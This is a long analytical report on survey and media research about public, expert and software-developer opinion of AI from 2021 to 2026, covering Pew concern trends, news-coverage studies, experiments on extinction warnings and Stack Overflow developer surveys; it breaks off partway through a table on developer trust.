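American opinion shifted sharply that year. The clearest measure comes from Pew Research Center, which asks whether, overall, "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel "more excited than concerned", "more concerned than excited" or "equally concerned and excited". Pew varies the order of the first two answers and always puts the mixed one last.

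| Survey dates | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1–7, 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 12–18, 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July 31–August 6, 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 12–18, 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |

In 2021 Pew worded the question differently. It first explained that AI computer programs "are designed to learn tasks that humans typically do", such as recognizing speech or pictures, and then asked about the increased use of these programs. This may have suggested something less threatening than the term "AI" does. But the 2021 and 2022 results are almost the same, so the change in wording probably had little effect, unless it offset a real change in opinion.

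The 14-point rise in concern came between two surveys that used the same wording and were both conducted entirely online, so a change of method does not explain it. The rise is also too large to be due to chance, since the Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* (2023) is based on a survey of 11,201 adults, and a simple random sample of that size has a margin of error of less than one point.

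Pew began its December 2022 survey 12 days after ChatGPT's release, and the launch had not yet made Americans more concerned. Whatever raised their concern happened, or took effect, over the next seven and a half months. In that time OpenAI released GPT-4, its rivals released chatbots, millions of people tried these products, newspapers wrote much more about AI, and experts issued both appeals. Pew did not measure concern in between, so it could have jumped in February, before either appeal, or in June, after both. In its press release, the Center for AI Safety cited a poll in which 61% of Americans thought AI threatened humanity's future, so many people were already worried when the center published its statement.

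Concern then stopped rising. It was about the same in August 2024 and stayed between 50% and 52% through June 2026. If warnings and news stories had raised concern a little each time people encountered them, concern should have kept rising. They may still have caused a single jump, if the people most easily worried became worried quickly.

Pew also asked how much people had heard about AI, which is the closest the survey comes to measuring early adoption. The share who had heard a lot rose from 26% to 33%. In this group, concern rose from 31% to 47% and excitement fell from 23% to 15%. Among people who had heard a little, concern rose from 39% to 58%. People who had heard a lot were still less concerned than others, but their concern had risen almost as much.

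The arrival of skeptics could explain much of the change in tone on Twitter during ChatGPT's first weeks. Newcomers are a less convincing explanation for the rise in concern among people who had heard a lot about AI. If nobody had left that group and its original members had kept their opinions, concern would have reached only about 46%, even if every newcomer had been more concerned than excited. Some people who were already following AI in 2022 almost certainly became more worried about it.

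Older people were more concerned than younger ones (61% of those aged 65 and over against 42% of those under 30). College graduates were more likely than other adults to think AI did more to help than hurt doctors in providing good care (46% against 32%). But they were also more likely to think it did more to hurt than help the privacy of people's personal information (59% against 50%).

### How much of the news was about danger?

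News coverage is an obvious possible cause of the jump because it increased so suddenly. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, collected articles from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, eight of them American, for the six months before and the six months after ChatGPT's release. The cleaned dataset contained 5,846 articles that mentioned AI, and the average number rose from 132 a month before the release to 842 a month after it.

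The study used software that labels the situations in a sentence, such as a warning or a risk, and the role each phrase plays in them. In a sentence about artists warning against AI-generated images, for example, it labels the artists as the speakers and the images as the topic. The researchers selected the labels related to danger and found that the share of articles with at least one of them rose from 37.7% to 44.8%.

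Part of this increase may be due to longer discussions of AI. The average article mentioned AI 8.8 times before the release and 11.8 times after it, which gave more opportunities to mention danger. The share of all labels that concerned danger, a fairer measure, rose from 1.76% to 2.19%, or by about a quarter.

The number of articles probably mattered more to readers than the share that used some language of danger. At these rates, the sites went from publishing about 50 articles a month with such language to about 377, a more than sevenfold increase. Articles without it also increased more than fivefold.

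News sites also presented AI as the source of the danger more often after the release. Two people each read 200 danger-related sentences from before the release and 200 from after it. One judged that AI was the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones, while the other found 31% and 67.5%. In the remaining sentences, AI was helping against a danger or no clear risk was present. The increase came partly from sentences about fraud and abuse and partly from vague references to the risks of AI, whose share roughly doubled. The data end on May 31, 2023, the day after the extinction statement, so news sites had already begun to write more about danger by then.

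Even so, most articles that mentioned AI did not report harm. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, gathered 31,252 articles published in the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa between January 2022 and October 2024. They used an OpenAI model to find articles that described an effect of AI on people or society, and then to summarize the harmful effects. The model found an effect in 67% of the articles and a harmful effect in 40%. These are probably underestimates, since the researchers found an effect in 77% of the 300 articles they read themselves. They also had to leave out articles behind paywalls.

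Next, the model sorted the harms into seven categories. The table gives the share of American articles in four of them. An article could fall into more than one category.

| Kind of harm | All American outlets | Left-leaning outlets | Right-leaning outlets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental | 37.3% | 36.7% | 25.7% |
| Malicious use | 31.1% | 36.2% | 43.1% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 20.2% | 24.9% | 36.1% |
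| Misinformation | 19.5% | 21.6% | 20.8% |

Another 20.0% of the American articles were about the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems. This category includes ordinary unreliability as well as loss of control, so articles about loss of control must have been a minority. Journalists wrote more about the harms that critics of the pause letter wanted people to discuss.

Left-leaning and right-leaning outlets often covered the same kind of AI risk with different stories. On discrimination, left-leaning outlets reported on mortgage algorithms that turned down applicants of color and on a wrongful arrest after a facial recognition error, while right-leaning outlets complained that chatbots were biased against conservatives. Articles about extinction or loss of control were more typical of the right, and the left wrote more about unreliable systems. Readers of either could therefore have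 become more concerned about AI, but for different reasons.

### Tone, business and the technology press

In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) compared the tone of AI stories with that of other news. They analyzed 8,924 articles about AI, published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 English-language outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East. Two language models stated the moral of each article in a sentence, reduced it to keywords and rated the article as negative, neutral or positive. The morals of North American articles were more often about risk, skepticism and greed, and less often about progress and cooperation, than those from the other regions. About 33% of North American AI articles were negative, compared with 13% to 15% in the other regions.

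Piper and Pearman also rated 4,000 articles from the same outlets that were not mainly about AI. About 41% of those from North America were negative, so coverage of AI there was less negative than coverage of other subjects. Cautionary morals were 15.1 percentage points more common in North American AI articles than in those from elsewhere, but the gap fell to 5.0 points after the researchers adjusted for how negative the articles were overall. This adjustment may go too far, since an article about AI harming someone is negative because of what AI did.

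Tone also varied by industry. North American articles were most negative when they connected AI with politics, and fairly negative when they connected it with media, entertainment and law. They were more positive about AI in health care, finance, retail and computer chips. The public similarly had high hopes for AI in medical research and little trust in it where information was concerned, but this similarity does not show whether news coverage shaped public opinion or followed it.

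The technology press was more favorable. *A Longitudinal Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Coverage in Technology-Focused News Media* (2025) covers 22,230 articles published up to July 2024 on the AI pages of ten outlets, including Wired, CNET and TechCrunch. Of the articles, 8,555 appeared after ChatGPT's release. The coverage expressed more positive than negative feeling overall, as measured by a classifier, though both increased after 2022. Business and investment was the most frequent topic after the release.

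TechCrunch, which covers start-ups and their investors, supplied the most articles and was among the most positive outlets, while Gizmodo was more negative than positive, so "technology press" covers quite different publications. The monthly figures also look unreliable, because the classifier was trained on tweets rather than news articles and its results changed sharply within a few months. The average article was 67% positive in April 2024, but by July more than half of the sentiment was negative.

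These figures cannot be compared with Piper and Pearman's because the methods differ. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a study of Swedish news, cites a more direct comparison, in which American articles on generative AI were more positive than those from other English-speaking countries, but mostly in specialized and local outlets. General newspapers seem to have been more guarded. *Disappointment or hype?* reports that coverage in three major American dailies was cautious, but more positive when developers or vendors were the only people discussing their own tools. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a similar mixture of fascination and unease in the New York Times, De Volkskrant in the Netherlands and Folha de S.Paulo in Brazil.

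People who followed AI through specialist sites may therefore have read more positive coverage than people who read about it in general newspapers, which could help explain why those who had heard a lot about AI were less concerned. But enthusiasts presumably also choose to read about technology, and their concern still rose in 2023.

### Did the news change people's minds?

Testing whether news raised concern requires knowing what particular people read and how their opinions changed. Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025) tried to measure both in the Netherlands in *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?* They surveyed the same people repeatedly during 2023 and analyzed 2,056 articles about ChatGPT from 11 Dutch news titles. They estimated each person's exposure by multiplying how often the person used each outlet by the number and tone of its ChatGPT articles in the four weeks before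 each survey.

News helped people find out about ChatGPT. Of those who had not heard of it, the researchers' model predicts that 54% of people with high exposure (one standard deviation above average) would do so by the next survey, compared with 45% of people with low exposure (one standard deviation below). But neither the amount nor the tone of the coverage had a detectable effect on whether people expected ChatGPT to make society better or worse. Opinions became slightly more favorable over the year, and the share of negative sentences about ChatGPT in the news fell.

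Dutch opinion of ChatGPT improved slightly around the time that American concern about AI jumped. The Dutch survey covered a single product and the American one covered AI in daily life, so the contrast may owe more to the questions than to the countries. Dubèl and colleagues also relied on people's reports of their reading habits at the start of the study, and such rough measures can hide small effects. Still, their results count against the idea that news coverage was bound to cause a panic.

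### Testing whether extinction warnings distract

Experiments provide firmer evidence about cause because participants are randomly assigned what to read. Hoes and Gilardi ran three between February and June 2024, with 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. All 10,800 participants came from Prolific, an opt-in panel.

Some participants read five headlines and opening passages about AI as an existential threat. Others read five about immediate harms or five about benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments they also rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how large their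 impact would be.

The table gives the effect of reading the existential-risk headlines, in points on each scale.

| What participants rated | Scale | First experiment | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 | not asked | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 | not asked | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
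| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so they corrected for the number of tests. Both increases for existential harm remained significant, as did the first experiment's increase for immediate harm. In that experiment, people who had read about extinction thought AI more capable of causing immediate harm, which is the opposite of what distraction would produce.

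One result does fit the objection. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower. The difference narrowly missed significance after correction (p = 0.051) and did not recur in the larger third experiment. Judging by the third experiment's p-value, the true effect there was probably between −0.2 and +0.4 points, so a substantial fall is unlikely. Participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they had read.

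However, this was a fairly weak test of whether the warnings distract people. Participants could give high ratings to both kinds of harm, whereas distraction is a problem when people have to choose between them. The researchers did ask some participants to rank risks, but they judged the distraction hypothesis by the separate ratings. Participants also read a handful of headlines once, after more than a year of public warnings, so the experiments are weak evidence about the effect of months of coverage or of hearing the warnings for the first time.

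In the experiments, existential-risk headlines moved opinion by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, and their clearest effect was on belief in existential risk. Pew asked about AI in daily life, so warnings about more immediate harms may have contributed more to the jump in its figures. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, who want to mobilize the public on AI, tested messages on 1,063 people for *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025). They concluded that concern rises when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health, and that appeals centered on extinction had not produced lasting engagement.

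The claim that warnings distract institutions is harder to test. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds it largely unsupported, because attention to present harms did not fall as discussion of extinction grew, and in some cases rose. But that attention might have grown faster without the warnings, so this is weaker evidence than it seems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people humanize AI, accepts Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence about individuals but leaves open whether the warnings affected funding, the choice of experts or regulators' priorities.

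## AI experts and the public compared, 2024 to 2026

Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is the largest comparison of AI experts' and the public's answers to the same questions. Pew surveyed 5,410 American adults in August 2024 and 1,013 AI experts between August and October of that year.

### How Pew found its experts

No register of AI experts exists, so Pew listed everyone who had presented or published at any of 21 AI conferences in 2023 and 2024. The conferences included large research meetings, one on the fairness of algorithms, and business events such as the AI in Finance Summit. Removing people who lived abroad left 8,377 names, and Pew found email addresses for 7,933 of them. It eventually offered a $25 gift card, and 1,013 people completed the survey, a response rate of 12%.

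The public survey had a lower response rate than the expert survey. Only 3% of the people Pew approached answered, counting refusals from the first recruitment letter onward. But Pew can weight the public's answers to match government statistics. Nobody has comparable figures for AI experts, so Pew left their answers unweighted and warns that they represent only the experts who responded. The expert survey's margin of error of ±3.1 points doesn't account for the possibility that experts who were enthusiastic or worried about AI may have been more willing to reply.

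Of the experts who replied, 74% were men, 79% were under 45, half were Asian, 66% worked at a college or university, and 21% worked at a private company. Most had started well before ChatGPT, since 82% had worked on or studied AI for at least five years. Nearly all (98%) had used a chatbot, compared with a third of the public.

### Hopes for work, shared fears for elections

When asked about the increased use of AI in daily life, 47% of the experts and 11% of the public were more excited than concerned, while 15% of the experts and 51% of the public were more concerned than excited. In each group, 38% were equally excited and concerned. 56% of the experts and 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, while 15% of the experts and 35% of the public expected a negative one.

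The gap was just as wide when Pew asked people about themselves. Of the experts, 76% thought AI was more likely to benefit than harm them and 15% thought the reverse. Of the public, 24% expected to benefit, 43% expected harm and 33% were unsure.

Pew also asked about AI's effect on ten areas of American life, putting each question to about half of each sample. The table gives the net scores, which may be off by a point or two because they are calculated from rounded percentages.

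| Area | Experts | Public | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| How people do their jobs | +64 | −13 | 77 |
| The economy | +60 | −10 | 70 |
| Medical care | +80 | +25 | 55 |
| School education | +41 | −10 | 51 |
| Arts and entertainment | +20 | −19 | 39 |
| Personal relationships | −22 | −39 | 17 |
| Criminal justice | +1 | −14 | 15 |
| The environment | −2 | −5 | 3 |
| The news people get | −38 | −41 | 3 |
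| Elections | −50 | −41 | −9 |

Experts were much more hopeful than the public about AI's effect on work, the economy, medicine and schools. They were hardly more hopeful about the news or the environment, and they were more pessimistic about elections, which 61% of them expected AI to harm. In each group, 55% were extremely or very concerned about biased decisions. Similarly, 70% of experts and 66% of the public were that concerned about people getting inaccurate information. But only 25% of experts were that concerned about job loss, compared with 56% of the public.

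The public was more likely than experts to think AI would lead to fewer jobs overall (64% against 39%), but the two groups gave similar answers about some occupations. In each group, 73% expected fewer jobs for cashiers, about 60% for journalists and about half for software engineers. Experts were more likely than the public to expect losses among truck drivers (62% against 33%) and lawyers (38% against 23%), while the public was more likely to expect them among teachers, musicians and doctors.

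Experts may have thought that gains elsewhere would make up for these losses, since 19% of them expected more jobs overall and another third expected little change. The question about "how people do their jobs" is also about the work itself rather than the number of workers, so someone who thinks AI will make offices more productive and put cashiers out of work could reasonably answer "positive". The groups differed most on productivity, with 74% of experts and 17% of the public thinking it extremely or very likely that AI would make people more productive.

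### Control, regulation and trust

Despite their enthusiasm for AI, most experts told Pew they worried more that the government would regulate it too little (56%) than too much (28%). The public's answers were similar (58% and 21%). Majorities of both groups had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively (53% of experts and 62% of the public) or in companies to develop and use it responsibly (55% and 59%).

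Slightly more than half of each group also wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives. Most of the other experts were comfortable with the control they had, while many of the other members of the public were unsure. Half of the experts could imagine someday trusting AI with important decisions about their lives, but only 13% of the public could. Experts therefore seem to distrust the institutions around AI almost as much as the public does, but to trust the technology far more.

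### Male and female experts

Male experts were much more optimistic than female experts. Among the men, 63% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country and 53% were more excited than concerned, compared with 36% and 30% of the women. The difference was especially large on education (68% of men and 42% of women expected a positive effect) and the environment (43% and 18%). Women were more likely to want greater control over AI in their lives, and only 27% of them thought AI's designers took women's views into account at least somewhat well, compared with 50% of the men.

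Female experts were more worried than male experts about data misuse, bias and inaccurate information, but roughly as worried about impersonation and job loss, according to *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI*, a chapter of the Pew study (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025).

Among the general public, 22% of men and 12% of women expected a positive effect on the country. This gap is smaller in percentage points than the gap among experts, but the ratio between the men's and women's figures is about the same. The gender gap differs more clearly between experts and the public in the negative answers. Female experts were about twice as likely as male experts to expect a negative effect (23% against 12%), while the public figures for women and men were close, at 37% and 32%.

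The makeup of the expert sample explains some of the gap between experts and the public. Among the public, men, younger people and Asian Americans were more favorable to AI than others, and the expert sample included many people from all three groups. But even if half the experts had been women, about 50% of the sample would still have expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 31% of Asian adults in the public survey, the most favorable group in the published tables. Pew interviewed Asian adults mainly in English, so the 31% figure may not hold for all Asian adults.

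### Expert answers presented as those of daily users

5W's *Daily AI users are +57. Everyone else is −42*, a study from a public-relations firm that promotes "power users" of AI, mislabels Pew's results for experts and the public as results for daily users and non-users. Citing Pew's April 2025 study, it states that 73% of daily users expect AI to improve jobs, compared with 23% of Americans who do not use it regularly, and that 75% of daily users and 24% of non-users expect to benefit personally.

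The percentages on jobs are exactly those Pew reported for AI experts and all U.S. adults. The percentages on personal benefit also match, except that Pew's figure for experts is 76%. 5W therefore mislabeled about a thousand conference authors and speakers as daily users, and all U.S. adults, including daily users, as people who don't use AI regularly. This error does not affect the firm's headline figures, which come from a different poll.

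Experts' answers shouldn't be read as those of heavy users, because the two groups differ greatly in size and experience. The 73% who thought AI would improve jobs came from a group made up mostly of people who study AI for a living. Heavy users are about a third of American adults by Annenberg's count, so the same percentage of them would be tens of millions of people.

### Risk and benefit in 71 scenarios

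In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) measured risk and benefit separately, then estimated how much each contributed to a person's overall judgment of AI.

The researchers wrote 71 short scenarios, each completing the phrase "In 10 years, AI...". These ranged from the fairly ordinary, such as AI carrying out medical diagnoses, to the extreme, such as AI destroying humanity. Each participant rated 15 randomly chosen scenarios on six-point scales with no middle answer. Participants rated how likely each scenario was, how risky it was for them personally, how useful it was, and whether it would be positive or negative overall, which the researchers call its value. The researchers also asked about risk to society, but dropped those answers because they closely tracked the ones on personal risk.

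The public sample consisted of 1,100 people from a German research panel, selected to resemble the population in age, gender, region and social status. The 119 experts were academic AI researchers whom the team reached through its own contacts, published email addresses and referrals. Of these, 77 were in Germany and 93 were men. Half of the experts had five years' experience or less, and 11 rated their own knowledge of AI as basic.

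The researchers converted all ratings to a scale from −100 to +100.

| Average over all scenarios | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | +25.2 | +12.7 |
| Risk | +19.3 | +34.7 |
| Benefit | +15.3 | −5.2 |
| Value | −4.0 | −19.7 |

The average ratings depend on which scenarios the researchers included, so the experts' slightly negative average for value does not mean that they disliked AI. The differences between the groups are more informative. Experts found the scenarios more likely, less risky, more useful and less negative than the public did. All four differences were statistically significant but small compared with the variation among individuals. Whether someone was an expert accounted for only about 6% of the variation in the four ratings taken together.

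Individual scenarios give a more detailed picture.

| "In 10 years, AI..." | Likelihood, experts | Likelihood, public | Value, experts | Value, public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| improves our health | +69 | +20 | +56 | +24 |
| decides on medical treatments | +47 | +30 | +39 | −15 |
| creates many jobs | +16 | −31 | +44 | −5 |
| divides society | +44 | +42 | −78 | −40 |
| is misused by criminals | +91 | +68 | −92 | −66 |
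| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24 | +18 | −51 | −46 |
| destroys humanity | −76 | −20 | −81 | −43 |

About 25 experts rated each scenario, so their averages have a margin of error of roughly 25 points, and only the larger gaps between experts and the public are meaningful. Still, the pattern resembles the one Pew found. Experts were more hopeful than the public about medicine and jobs, but they were no less troubled by crime or social division and, if anything, rated those outcomes worse.

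Brauner and colleagues noticed that experts' ratings varied more across scenarios than the public's, and took this as a sign of more discriminating judgment. Careless answers could also explain the public's narrower range, because they pull every average toward the middle. The public's average rating for the destruction of humanity was −43 on a scale that went down to −100, which suggests that some people answered carelessly or did not take the question literally. The researchers removed people who failed an attention check or rushed through the survey, but some inattentive ones probably remained.

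### How much risk and benefit count

To find out how people combine risk and benefit, Brauner and colleagues averaged each participant's ratings and ran a regression for each group. On the −100 to +100 scale, the results were:

Experts: value = −10.1 − 0.195 × risk + 0.623 × benefit

Public: value = −3.6 − 0.361 × risk + 0.703 × benefit

Among members of the public who found AI equally useful, those who rated its risk 10 points higher rated AI 3.6 points lower overall, on average (coefficient −0.361). Among experts, the same difference in risk went with a drop of only about 2 points. Benefit counted about three times as much as risk among experts and about twice as much among the public. The difference between the groups in the weight of risk is about two and a half times its standard error, so it is probably not due to chance, but the difference in the weight of benefit could easily be.

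In these equations, the whole gap between how experts and the public value AI comes from their different ratings of risk and benefit, not from the different weights they give to each. Putting the public's average ratings into the experts' equation gives a value of about −20, almost exactly what the public gave. Putting the experts' ratings into the public's equation gives about 0, slightly above the experts' own average. If the public rated risk and benefit as experts do, its score would rise by about 20 points, about 14 from seeing more benefit and about 6 from seeing less risk.

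The finding that experts give risk less weight also depends on comparing people with one another. When the researchers compared the 71 scenarios instead, experts marked down risky scenarios about as heavily as the public did, with risk coefficients of −0.483 for experts and −0.504 for the public.

People who saw more risk in AI tended to see less benefit, but this correlation was stronger among the public (−0.64) than among experts (−0.30). Experts were better able, or more willing, to regard AI as both dangerous and useful.

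### Estimates of extreme risk

Experts also thought catastrophe less likely than the public did. Pew found that 35% of the public and 20% of experts thought AI was extremely or very likely to cause major harm to humans within 20 years. Nearly half of the experts called it unlikely, compared with 18% of the public. "Major harm" may mean something well short of extinction, but in the German study the gap was also wide for the destruction of humanity and the loss of human control. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) cites an earlier comparison in which American voters rated large-scale risks to society as more likely and more serious than AI experts did, although both groups favored regulation.

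Experts can think a catastrophe unlikely and still take it seriously. According to *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, AI researchers in the largest survey up to that time gave non-negligible probabilities to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. The survey covered researchers who had recently published in leading AI venues. It took place in the fall of 2023, after the pause letter and the extinction statement, so its results are now three years old.

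A rating scale does not separate experts who think a catastrophe is unlikely from those who think it is impossible, a difference that matters enormously to a policymaker. The experts' average of −76 for the destruction of humanity lies between the two lowest of the six answers. A researcher who put the chance at one in twenty would probably have chosen one of those two answers, and so would one who thought it impossible.

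Probability forecasts avoid that problem. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a Forecasting Research Institute project that regularly collects forecasts about AI from experts, "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and about 1,400 members of the public. Most of the public group had taken part in earlier research and were unusually engaged, so they may not be typical of the population even after weighting to match it.

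Question wording can cause problems even when forecasters are careful. One question described slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI by 2030 and asked what percentage of the panel would eventually say each description best matched what happened. A person who answers 25% for rapid progress is predicting how the panel will vote, which is different from giving rapid progress a one-in-four chance. Critics also objected that even the slow scenario assumed very capable AI. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its report after criticism of the question's framing, according to a comment on its *Introducing LEAP*.

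*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in April and May 2026 both groups on the panel expected AI to have a greater impact by 2040 than they had in the summer of 2025. Pew's 2024 survey was too early to show this change among experts. The scale measures the size of AI's impact, so a higher forecast could reflect more hope, more fear or both. Pew Research Center's measure of public concern hardly changed over a similar period.

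### Do experts know more, or have more to gain?

One explanation for the gap is that experts understand AI better. They were much more likely than the public to think that AI could already outperform professional drivers (51% against 19%), which may be why more of them expected truck drivers to lose work. The public was also unsure far more often. Experts were at least as worried as the public about elections, inaccurate information and criminal misuse, which we might not expect if they were simply promoting their field.

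However, people who are skilled at building AI may not know how it will affect society, or even know the arguments about its dangers. Partly for this reason, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe.) The survey separated safety researchers from academics and people in industry, and tested how familiar they were with theoretical research on AI safety. An average over all experts combines the views of people who have studied the case for catastrophe with those of people who may never have read it.

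The other explanation is that experts gain more from AI. Most of them expect to benefit personally, and among those who gave a definite answer, 84% expected to benefit themselves and 79% expected the country to. Among members of the public who gave a definite answer, the figures were 36% and 33%. The two figures are close in both groups, so people may be judging AI's effect on the country partly by what they expect it to do for them.

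Copyright is a clearer case, because technical knowledge does not settle what companies should be allowed to do. In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, Loakman and Lin (2026) asked 76 AI practitioners and 212 members of the public, most of them in Europe, whether companies should be free to train AI on public data without the copyright holders' explicit consent. Of the practitioners, 31% were in favor, compared with 4% of the public. Loakman and Lin point to a possible conflict of interest, since practitioners are often well paid and easier access to data may speed up their research and careers. They also suggest that practitioners know how slow and expensive licensing is. Despite this possible interest, 64% of the practitioners were opposed. The samples were small and came partly from university mailing lists and Reddit, so the exact percentages are not reliable, but the gap is too wide to be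 explained by chance.

Comparing experts by employer is another way to test the influence of self-interest. In Pew's survey, 39% of experts at private companies had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 60% of those at universities. Company experts may be loyal to their employers, or they may see precautions that outsiders do not. But employer made little difference on the broader questions. Among company experts, 63% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country and 80% expected to benefit personally, compared with 55% and 75% of university experts. If company salaries were the main cause of experts' optimism, academics should have been much closer to the public's 17% and 24%. However, academics also have careers and grants at stake, and many students hope to work in industry.

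Neither explanation easily accounts for the difference between male and female experts. Both sexes qualified for the survey in the same way, and both presumably profit from the growth of AI, yet they were 27 points apart on whether it would be good for the country. Women may work in different parts of the field or earn less from it. They may also give more weight to the people they think AI's designers overlook.

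Superforecasters' reputations depend on accuracy and most do not work in AI, so comparing their forecasts with those of AI experts is a partial check on the experts' self-interest. Both groups raised their forecasts of AI's impact, which suggests that professional enthusiasm does not fully explain the experts' revision. This is little evidence of whether the experts are right to expect the impact to be good.

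Surveys that recruit from conference lists mostly reach academics, which leaves a larger gap in the evidence about the people building the most advanced models. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), which compares what AI researchers and the public believe about whether AI could have experiences, recommends surveying these developers separately. They probably know the most about what new models can do, but many also have the most money at stake, so their answers alone would not show which of the two shaped their views. Following students from before they choose to study AI would be more useful, because it would show whether their hopes came before or after that choice.

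## Software developers' use and opinion of AI, 2023 to 2026

Most software developers use AI without building it, so they have less reason than AI experts to defend the technology. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer website for programmers, has the longest record of their opinions. It has surveyed developers every year since 2011 and began asking about AI tools in 2023.

The table combines figures from Stack Overflow's *Hype or not?* (2023), *2024 Developer Survey*, *Developer Survey 2025* and *Developer Survey 2026*. "Favorable" means favorable to using AI tools in one's own work.

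| Year | Survey responses | Use AI tools | Favorable | Who gave an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | About 90,000 | 44% | 77% | Probably users and people planning to use AI |
| 2024 | About 65,000 | 62% | 72% | Users and people planning to use AI |
| 2025 | 49,009 | 79% | 60% | Nearly everyone who answered the question about use |
| 2026 | 30,903 | New question | 62% | Probably few non-users |

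In 2026 Stack Overflow changed its question about use, and respondents now select the kinds of AI tool they use at work (Our World in Data, *Share of professional software developers using AI tools*, 2026). Stack Overflow reported that 80% used AI for at least an hour a day, compared with 47% who used AI tools daily in 2025. Part of that increase may come from the new wording.

Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 71% of daily users viewed AI favorably, compared with 62% of all respondents. If about 80% of those who gave an opinion were daily users, only about a quarter of the rest would have been favorable. Opinion therefore varies considerably even within an occupation that adopted AI early, though people who like a tool also tend to use it more.

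### Why favorable opinion fell in 2025

Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) attributes the fall in favorable views of AI tools, from 72% in 2024 to 60% in 2025, to frustration with the tools. But the group answering the question also changed. The number of answers suggests that in 2024 Stack Overflow asked only people who used AI tools or planned to. In 2025 nearly all respondents answered, including the 16.2% who had no plans to use AI.

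If none of the 16.2% with no plans to use AI had a favorable opinion, all the favorable answers, 59.7% of the total, would have come from the 83.8% who used AI or planned to. Favorable opinion in that group would then be 71% (59.7 divided by 0.838), a fall of about one point instead of 12. If one in ten of the people with no plans to use AI was favorable, the figure would be 69%, still a small fall.

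Unfavorable opinion rose from 6% to 20%, and the change in who answered the question is less likely to explain all of that rise. Some people with no plans to use AI were presumably indifferent to it, in which case some of the new unfavorable answers came from users.

Among people learning to code, the share with a favorable view of AI fell from 72% to 53% in 2025, and the same calculation raises the 2025 figure only to 66%. For professional developers, it gives 72%, the same as in 2024.

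Learners may have changed their minds because they worried that AI was doing the work they were supposed to learn from. A fifth of all respondents in 2025 said they had become less confident in their own problem-solving. Unreliable output is a poor explanation for the change, because learners trusted AI's accuracy more than professionals did (37% against 32%). Fear for their jobs doesn't explain it well either, since 15% of learners saw AI as a threat to their jobs in both years, according to Stack Overflow's *Getting ready for 2026 results* (2026).

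### "Almost right, but not quite"

In 2025, 66% of developers said they had encountered "AI solutions that are almost right, but not quite", and 45% said debugging AI-generated code took more time. (Stack Overflow's blog post attaches these two percentages to the wrong complaints.) Developers lose less time on code that fails at once, which is easy to reject, than on what ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) describes as output that looks plausible and compiles (the computer accepts it as a valid program) but doesn't do the job.

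Stack Overflow first asked about these frustrations in 2025, so the answers cannot show whether they had become more common. It did ask about complex tasks in both 2024 and 2025. Among people who rated the tools' performance on such tasks, 36% called it good or very good in both years, while the share who called it bad or very poor rose from 43% to 48%. This is consistent with a modest increase in frustration, though the 2025 figures may include some people who rarely used AI.

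The recovery in 2026 is small and uncertain. Favorable opinion rose by about two points, but unfavorable opinion also rose, from 20.4% to 21.5%, so the net score went from +39 to +41. The share who were "very favorable" rose more, from 23% to 32%. However, Stack Overflow had renamed the next option down from "favorable" to "somewhat favorable", which may have led people who simply liked AI to choose the top category.

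The small recovery may be misleading if non-users were mostly missing from the 2026 answers. It would then be fairer to compare the 2026 figure with the 2025 figure for users, which was probably about 70%, and opinion would have worsened.

Better tools could still have improved some developers' opinions of AI. Use of AI agents, which carry out a series of steps with little supervision, rose from 31% of respondents in 2025 to 59% in a smaller Stack Overflow survey in April 2026. Among agent users in 2025, 69% said agents had increased their productivity, but only 38% said agents had improved the quality of their code.

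### How trust "rose" from 31% to 87%

A new set of answer options produced the rise in trust that Stack Overflow reported in 2026. More than 87% of respondents had some trust in AI's output, which Stack Overflow called "a huge increase from 31% last year".

In 2025 Stack Overflow asked developers how much they trusted the accuracy of AI output in their work. The neutral share below is 100% minus the combined share of the other four answers.

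| Answers in 2025 | Share |
|---|---|
| Highly trust | 3.1% |
| Somewhat trust | 29.6% |
| Neither trust nor distrust | 21.6% |
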